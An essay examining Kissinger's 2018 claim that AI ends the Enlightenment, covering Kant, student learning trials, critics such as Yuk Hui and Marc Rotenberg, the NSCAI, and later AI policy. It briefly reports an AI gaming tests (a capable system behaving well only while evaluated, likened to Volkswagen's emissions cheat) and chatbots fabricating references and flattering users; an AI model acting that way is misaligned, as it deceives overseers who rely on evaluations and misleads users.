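If Eisenstein is right, we should examine what AI does to texts, and Kissinger has some cause for worry there. A language model writes a new answer each time, and a small change in the question can change the answer. When Kissinger and his co-authors asked ChatGPT for six references on his thoughts about technology, only one title was real, and it had the wrong date. The blog A Working Library warns that such text could erode the fixity that Eisenstein thought learning required. But people can save, publish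 and check what a model writes, and the computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is as fixed as any printed page.

If Johns is right, AI's effect on reason depends mostly on whether reviewers, publishers, courts and schools learn to test what it produces. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, where they reject the common view of large models as intelligent agents and compare them with earlier systems for organising information. The view of models as agents is harder to dismiss now that a Claude model has found the core of a new algorithm without human help. A printing press cannot do this, so the comparison with print is weakest here.

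Johns's view also supports a better argument for urgency than Kissinger's own. Readers and printers had centuries to work out how to make books trustworthy, whereas ChatGPT had more than a million users within days of its launch. Institutions that could in principle civilise AI may not have time.

### Kant's "book that thinks for me"

Whether reason survives also depends on what the Enlightenment was. In *What Is Enlightenment*, Kant called reliance on other people's guidance "nonage", the condition of a minor. He considered it self-imposed when people have the understanding but lack the courage to use it, and he thought laziness was a large part of the problem. "If I have a book that thinks for me", he wrote, or a pastor to serve as a conscience, or a doctor to choose a diet, there is no need to make an effort. Kant, one of the Enlightenment's chief philosophers, therefore counted books,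 the product of the printing press, among the ways people avoid thinking.

On Kant's definition, deference to machines threatens the Enlightenment more directly than opacity does, because people fail in courage when they accept a machine's answer to a question they could have thought through, but not when the question is truly beyond human understanding. The 2018 essay did not quite recognise this, but the 2023 essay does. It says that even fully interpretable and accurate AI would leave problems of human conduct, and that critical thinking and writing may wither if people use their brains less.

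Kant thought an officer must obey orders and a citizen must pay taxes, so long as both were free to criticise the orders or the taxes in public. By analogy, a doctor could follow a hospital's diagnostic software and still publish evidence that it makes mistakes. Opacity makes such criticism harder, because it is harder to dispute a decision that comes without reasons, but the doctor can still compare the software's predictions with what happened to the patients.

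Kant wrote that he lived in an "age of enlightenment" but not yet in an enlightened age, because most people still relied on guardians to think for them. Kissinger tends to compare AI's users with the great thinkers of the 18th century, but it is fairer to compare them with ordinary people before AI, who already took many of their beliefs from others.

### What students lose, and when they gain

Experiments on learning can show whether AI makes people more dependent, at least over short periods. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics and then sat an exam without AI. One group practised with only their usual materials. A second could use a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, built on GPT-4. A third used the same model, instructed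 to give hints and withhold the answer.

| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Many students with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for the answers. They did not realise that they had learned less, which is worrying on Kant's account, because people who do not notice their dependence have no reason to end it. Yet both AI groups used the same opaque underlying model, and their exam results differed because of how the researchers had set up the model for each group.

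In a Harvard trial reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues had 194 physics students take one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor to take students through problems one step at a time, so in this case AI supplied the teachable steps that Kissinger and his co-authors feared it would remove.

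Both trials measured what students learned over a few lessons, so neither can show what decades of relying on AI would do to adults or to a society. They count against any claim that AI weakens reasoning regardless of how people use it. But they also support Kissinger's warning about "merely accepting the results" more than anything in his essay does, because students who could get answers without effort often took them and did worse later.

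The Princeton historian David A. Bell has a similar worry about reading. He argues that AI is shedding Enlightenment values, according to an essay in reply from the technology publisher O'Reilly. He cites Montesquieu and Voltaire, who wanted books to leave part of the work to the reader, whereas a chatbot follows the user's lead and often flatters them. According to the reply, much of this is right, but the choice is the user's, because people can argue with an AI's essay as they would with Voltaire's. In the Turkish trial, many students given an ordinary chatbot did not argue with it, which suggests that this is a lot to expect of users.

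Alliance Française de Seattle's *Sapere Aude* is more hopeful. Its author builds conversational AI and admits to facing the tension between emancipation and dependency every day. The essay reduces the Enlightenment to dialogue, knowledge and tolerance, and finds a counterpart to each in generative AI. But Kant's definition of enlightenment requires people to think for themselves, and a machine that can hold a dialogue does not guarantee that its user will do so.

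### Whether the Enlightenment is ending at all

The blog Boing Boing objected in May 2018 that Kissinger's complaints about search engines, tailored results and relative truth concerned "the entire 21st century" and not AI. The objection is fair to several paragraphs of the essay. Kissinger would reply that the internet "prefigures" problems that AI will make worse, and chatbots that give an answer instead of a page of links support him to some extent. But if the damage was already under way, AI looks less like a new printing press and more like the next stage of a familiar change. Readers in the 16th and 17th centuries also complained that print was multiplying errors and giving them too much information. Kissinger makes nearly the same complaint about the internet, yet he credits print with the Age of Reason.

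Boing Boing is less fair when it says that Kissinger expects robots to become our overlords, a scenario he treated as science fiction.

In a 2019 reply to Kissinger, the philosopher Hui denies that the Enlightenment has ended. He agrees that modern technology spread Enlightenment thought around the world, but he thinks technology also embodies a form of rationality, so its spread continues the Enlightenment's project of making one kind of reason universal. On this view, AI continues the Enlightenment, even if the results look little like what Voltaire hoped for.

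Kissinger has a good answer to Hui's argument. If the Enlightenment is a kind of rationality built into machines, it could keep flourishing in a world where nobody reasons, which Kant would have called its defeat. Hui shows that Enlightenment technology is continuing, which Kissinger never disputed, but leaves open whether people will keep using their own understanding.

Hui is more convincing when he says that Kissinger leaves out politics. European powers used ships, maps and weapons to colonise much of the world, and they presented their own form of reason as universal. Kissinger describes the Enlightenment as a change in what people believed, and his one colonial image, the Incas facing the Spanish, puts all of humanity in the place of the conquered. He also says that the Age of Reason produced the present world order. Colonialism is a large part of that order's history, so his account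 is incomplete even if his subject was knowledge rather than empire.

Hui also connects the essay to Oswald Spengler, one of the subjects of Kissinger's undergraduate thesis. In 1931 Spengler wrote that the "white" peoples had blundered by sharing their technical knowledge with the rest of the world, and he pointed to Japan's victory over Russia in 1905. Hui thinks Kissinger echoes this when he describes a civilisation past its height and then urges the United States to make AI a national priority because other countries already have. The resemblance is real but limited. Spengler thought decline was fated, and if Kissinger had agreed, he would have had little reason to ask for a presidential commission on AI.

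Hui's most practical complaint is that Kissinger tells computer scientists to learn from philosophy without specifying "which history and which philosophy". Kissinger could reply that he was asking for a philosophy to be worked out, so naming one in advance would defeat the purpose. That answer is reasonable for an essay but gives a commission almost nothing to start from, and he and others later tried to fill the gap. Hui proposes that different cultures develop technology in different directions, drawing on their own ideas of how people relate to the natural world, instead of all racing along one path set by Europe.

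Hui rejects the main claim of Kissinger's essay but ends by taking the essay as "an invitation to think" and borrowing its closing warning about starting too late. These positions are consistent because Kissinger's questions about what people will do with their own reason do not depend on his history of the printing press.

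## What came of the commission and the philosophy he asked for?

Kissinger ended the essay by recommending that the US government consider "a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision" and make AI a high priority, above all for the sake of "relating AI to humanistic traditions". No president appointed such a commission, but Congress set up a different one, on national security. Kissinger spent his last five years trying to write some of the philosophy he had asked for himself.

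Kissinger wanted thinkers because he believed that everyone else was preoccupied with other things. In his view, scientists wanted to find out what was possible, technology companies saw "commercial vistas of fabulous scale", and philosophers either did not know how AI worked or were overawed by it. He predicted that governments would be more likely to study AI's uses for security and intelligence than to explore "the transformation of the human condition". He did not say how many thinkers he had in mind, when they should report or what powers they should have.

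### What Mattis did with the essay

In May 2018, within weeks of the essay's publication, the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, sent Donald Trump a copy with a four-paragraph memo, as Cade Metz (2018) reported that August in The New York Times. He warned that the United States was not keeping pace with China and asked for a national strategy. According to VentureBeat (2018), he also asked for a presidential commission that would make the country a leader in defence and in the broader "transformation of the human condition".

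That last phrase is Kissinger's. He had used it for the subject that governments would neglect because they were preoccupied with security, but Mattis turned it into another contest for the United States to win. It is much less clear what it would mean to lead in changing the human condition than to lead in AI weapons.

The Pentagon seems to have borrowed from the essay again. Kissinger complained that the country had not "systematically explored" AI's full scope, "studied its implications" or begun "the process of ultimate learning". In the preface to its 2018 AI strategy, the Pentagon promised the same three steps, in the same order and in nearly the same words, except that it would learn about AI's "impact on defense". The preface doesn't mention Kissinger, but the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Pentagon's change limits his programme to defense, the one field he expected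 governments to study anyway.

Metz could not establish whether the memo had any effect. The White House had already announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on May 10, MeriTalk reported, but its members were officials who would advise on research and development.

Kissinger made his case that December at a White House meeting that included the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Qualcomm and Oracle. The Washington Examiner's *Henry Kissinger warns tech, political leaders at White House about unregulated AI* relies on one unnamed source, who said that Kissinger shared his views and referred the group to his essay. Trump arrived after most of the discussion and talked about trade.

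### The commission that Congress created

By then Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year. Eric Schmidt, Kissinger's regular partner in discussions of AI, became its chair. The essay can't be credited with the commission, because bills to create it had already been introduced in both houses when the essay came out in mid-May 2018. Representative Elise Stefanik introduced the House bill on March 20, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), and LegiScan (2018) dates the Senate version to May 9.

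Congress revised the bill before passing it that summer, so the essay could in principle have influenced the final wording, but the revisions narrowed the commission's remit on ethics. Stefanik's bill directed the commission to consider the ethics of AI "as it will be used for future applications". The final remit, which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) set out in its organisational papers, covers only applications "related to national security and defense". Ethics was one of ten items, and Congress had dropped the bill's separate item on protecting privacy.

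According to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, leading members of congressional committees nominated 12 of its 15 members, cabinet secretaries nominated three, and the president chose none. Mattis, who had just urged the president to read Kissinger, filled both of his seats with computer scientists, William Mark of the research institute SRI International and Andrew Moore, who ran AI for Google's cloud business.

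The other members included the co-chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business and a research director at Microsoft. Their knowledge was useful, but their companies also stood to sell the government the technology the commission was likely to recommend. No philosopher or historian was a member. Jason Matheny, who had worked on threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who had founded a hundred-year study of AI, were probably the closest to what Kissinger wanted. The commission did consult ethicists, according to the *Preface* to its final report.

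That report came out in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025. They also wanted a White House council on technological competition, an academy to train digital staff for the government, $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for making chips.

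The letter quotes Kissinger, though not on the Enlightenment. Schmidt and Work used his remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least to argue for spending money quickly. They called the contest with China "a values competition" and condemned China's use of AI for surveillance and repression, but they treated democratic values as something Americans already had and needed to defend. Kissinger worried that AI might change people's values even in a country that won the competition.

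The NSCAI still did what Congress asked, and Congress had adopted a number of its recommendations before the final report appeared. Kissinger was also on good terms with the commission and spoke at its conference in November 2019. According to Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter Human Consciousness*, he recalled there that he had told a group of students, "You work on the applications, I work on the implications."

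Kissinger and Schmidt themselves provided the best evidence that the NSCAI was not the commission Kissinger had asked for. In November 2021, just after it finished its work, they and Daniel Huttenlocher published *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI* in The Wall Street Journal. They called for a commission "administered by the government but staffed by many thinkers in many domains", with experts in philosophy, psychology and history as well as in medicine and business. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI for more than two years, and he evidently thought it had not done this work.

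### Kissinger's own attempts

Kissinger's first sequel was *The Metamorphosis*, which he wrote with Schmidt and Huttenlocher for The Atlantic in August 2019. It corrects the 2018 essay's worst mistake, the claim that AI establishes its own objectives. The three men write instead that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals". They still worry that AI is opaque and compare it to the oracle at Delphi, which left people to interpret its answers.

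They also apply the idea of opacity to war. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what the other has, and arms-control treaties depend on disclosure and inspection. An AI weapon may be valuable because an enemy knows nothing about it, so a country that described it in negotiations would lose that advantage. This argument is more precise than anything about strategy in the 2018 essay, and it requires only ordinary military secrecy, not machines beyond human understanding.

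*The Metamorphosis* contains the first practical proposals. These include auditing AI systems, correcting them when they misrepresent human values, and requiring a person to take part in high-stakes tasks such as reading X-rays. The essay also suggests a field of "AI ethics" modeled on bioethics, although researchers were already holding conferences on the fairness and accountability of algorithms. Its oddest idea is to program digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions. That might stop people from taking their convictions from a machine, but it would also prevent them from arguing with one, and a technology company would have to decide which questions counted as philosophical.

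The three men also declared the AI revolution "unstoppable". In 2018 Kissinger had mostly asked questions, including how to prevent AI from doing harm. If nobody can stop or redirect the technology, a commission can only advise people on how to adapt to it.

*The Age of AI* (2021) extended the argument to book length. Joseph Nye (2021), a Harvard political scientist, called the book fascinating and took its main warning to be that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason. In 2018 Kissinger had said that AI did not think but only memorised and computed. In the newspaper article that accompanied the book, he and his co-authors credited AI with more, suggesting that it perceives "aspects of reality humans cannot". If so, people would have a reason to defer to AI that was absent from the 2018 essay.

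Marc Rotenberg objected to this in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology. He was not a neutral reader, since the privacy organisation he used to lead had sued the NSCAI for its records. He admired the 2018 essay and thought the book had abandoned it. He wrote that Kissinger's warning that AI would make faster and bigger mistakes was "nowhere to be found", replaced by a belief that AI's advance was inevitable and that opponents lacked courage. The book uses Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, which is about the limits of human knowledge, to prepare readers for machines that know more. Rotenberg answered with Kant's essay on enlightenment, in which Kant tells people to use their own understanding.

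Rotenberg is right about inevitability, which the authors had already asserted in 2019. He also has a good objection to their proposal to license AI systems after testing their proficiency. Volkswagen programmed its cars to meet emissions limits only during tests, and a capable AI system might likewise behave well only while being tested. He goes too far when he says that the authors want people to simply accept an AI's refusal of credit or a job interview. In the article that accompanied the book, they reject both "deferring to AI" and "resisting it" and ask for a middle course, though a vague one, that protects human dignity and moral agency.

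By 2023 Kissinger was more worried about catastrophe. In a remark that Fortune quoted that May, he said he was trying to do "what I did with respect to nuclear weapons" and draw attention to how much AI mattered. In October, a few weeks before he died, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs. They urged the American and Chinese presidents to discuss AI's dangers directly and to set up a joint expert group to advise them. They accepted that nuclear arms control was an imperfect model, because private companies lead the development of AI and software is easy to copy.

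In the article, Kissinger and Allison asked particular people to take a particular action, which Kissinger had not done in 2018. They did so by turning from human reason to limits on AI. Two governments can agree to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions without having any view about human reason. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nothing shows that the article led to this agreement, but it is the sort of result Kissinger and Allison hoped for.

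*Genesis*, which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out in November 2024, a year after his death. Daniel S. Smith, reviewing it on The Times of Israel's blogs, describes a vision in which AI could bring "unprecedented abundance" but also carries significant risks. The book's main contribution to the philosophy Kissinger had asked for is an attempt to say what AI should respect. The three men ask whether people should change themselves to keep up with machines or make machines more like people, and they are wary of changing people. To make machines more human, they propose that AI follow explicit rules and also absorb the unwritten norms that people learn by living among others. They also want AI to have a definition of human dignity, and they base theirs on the fact that people are vulnerable and mortal but can still choose to act well.

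This is the closest Kissinger came to supplying the philosophy he had asked for. It is more useful than his request, because an engineer can at least try to train a model on unwritten norms. But people in different societies, and often in the same family, live by different norms, so the authors still have to answer Yuk Hui's question about which philosophy they mean. Their definition of dignity explains why people matter, but it does little to help a machine decide between two people whose interests conflict.

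### Who is writing the philosophy in 2026

The US government has continued to approach AI much as Kissinger predicted. Its national security memorandum on AI of June 2026 concerns security and competition. In October, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). Kissinger had wanted a president to take charge of the subject, and Trump did, but he chose an intelligence chief to lead the work. Neither the memorandum nor the task force is an inquiry into how AI affects the way people think.

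AI companies have done more about the essay's other request, that developers ask themselves Kissinger's questions and build the answers into their engineering. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. Its rival Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, and the lead author, Amanda Askell, is a philosopher.

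Kissinger would probably have been pleased to find philosophers working at AI companies, but the documents these companies write are far from a national vision. Each company writes its own, can change it at any time, and has to make money from the models it describes. The documents also mostly cover how a model should behave, while Kissinger's hardest questions were about what happens to the people who use it. OpenAI's value of human agency comes closest to addressing those questions, but a model can respect a user's choices even when the user chooses to stop thinking.

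This doesn't mean that the government should have appointed the eminent thinkers. Eminence is a poor guide to whether someone can judge a new technology, and Kissinger's own career is an example. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* introduces him as a "former Theranos board member". Theranos falsely claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder of defrauding investors. Mattis had been on the board too. A public commission could hire its own experts, which makes it safer than a company board that depends on what managers tell it, but its members would still need to know which experts to believe.

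Time is another difficulty. The NSCAI published its final report 20 months before ChatGPT appeared. Its members anticipated the problem and issued recommendations as they went along, because assessing AI at a single moment was, they wrote, "like trying to catch lightning in a bottle". A commission on human reason would have to wait longer for its evidence, because two years is too short to learn how a lifetime of using chatbots affects people.

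It also seems odd to respond to the risk that people will stop thinking by asking a few distinguished people for a national philosophy. Kant called such people guardians, and he wanted the public to outgrow them. A commission could avoid becoming a guardian by publishing its arguments and inviting people to dispute them, but then the public debate would matter more than its members' eminence.

Commissions of this kind have sometimes worked. In 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Its members, who included doctors, lawyers and a theologian, disagreed about the moral status of an embryo. The committee still recommended a 14-day limit on keeping embryos alive in a laboratory, and Parliament made that limit law in 1990. The committee had specific practices to consider and a legislature prepared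 to act on its recommendations. "A national vision" for AI is too broad a task for this approach. A commission could do more with a narrower question, such as whether a bank may refuse somebody a loan based on a model that nobody can explain, or whether schools should give children chatbots that do their homework.
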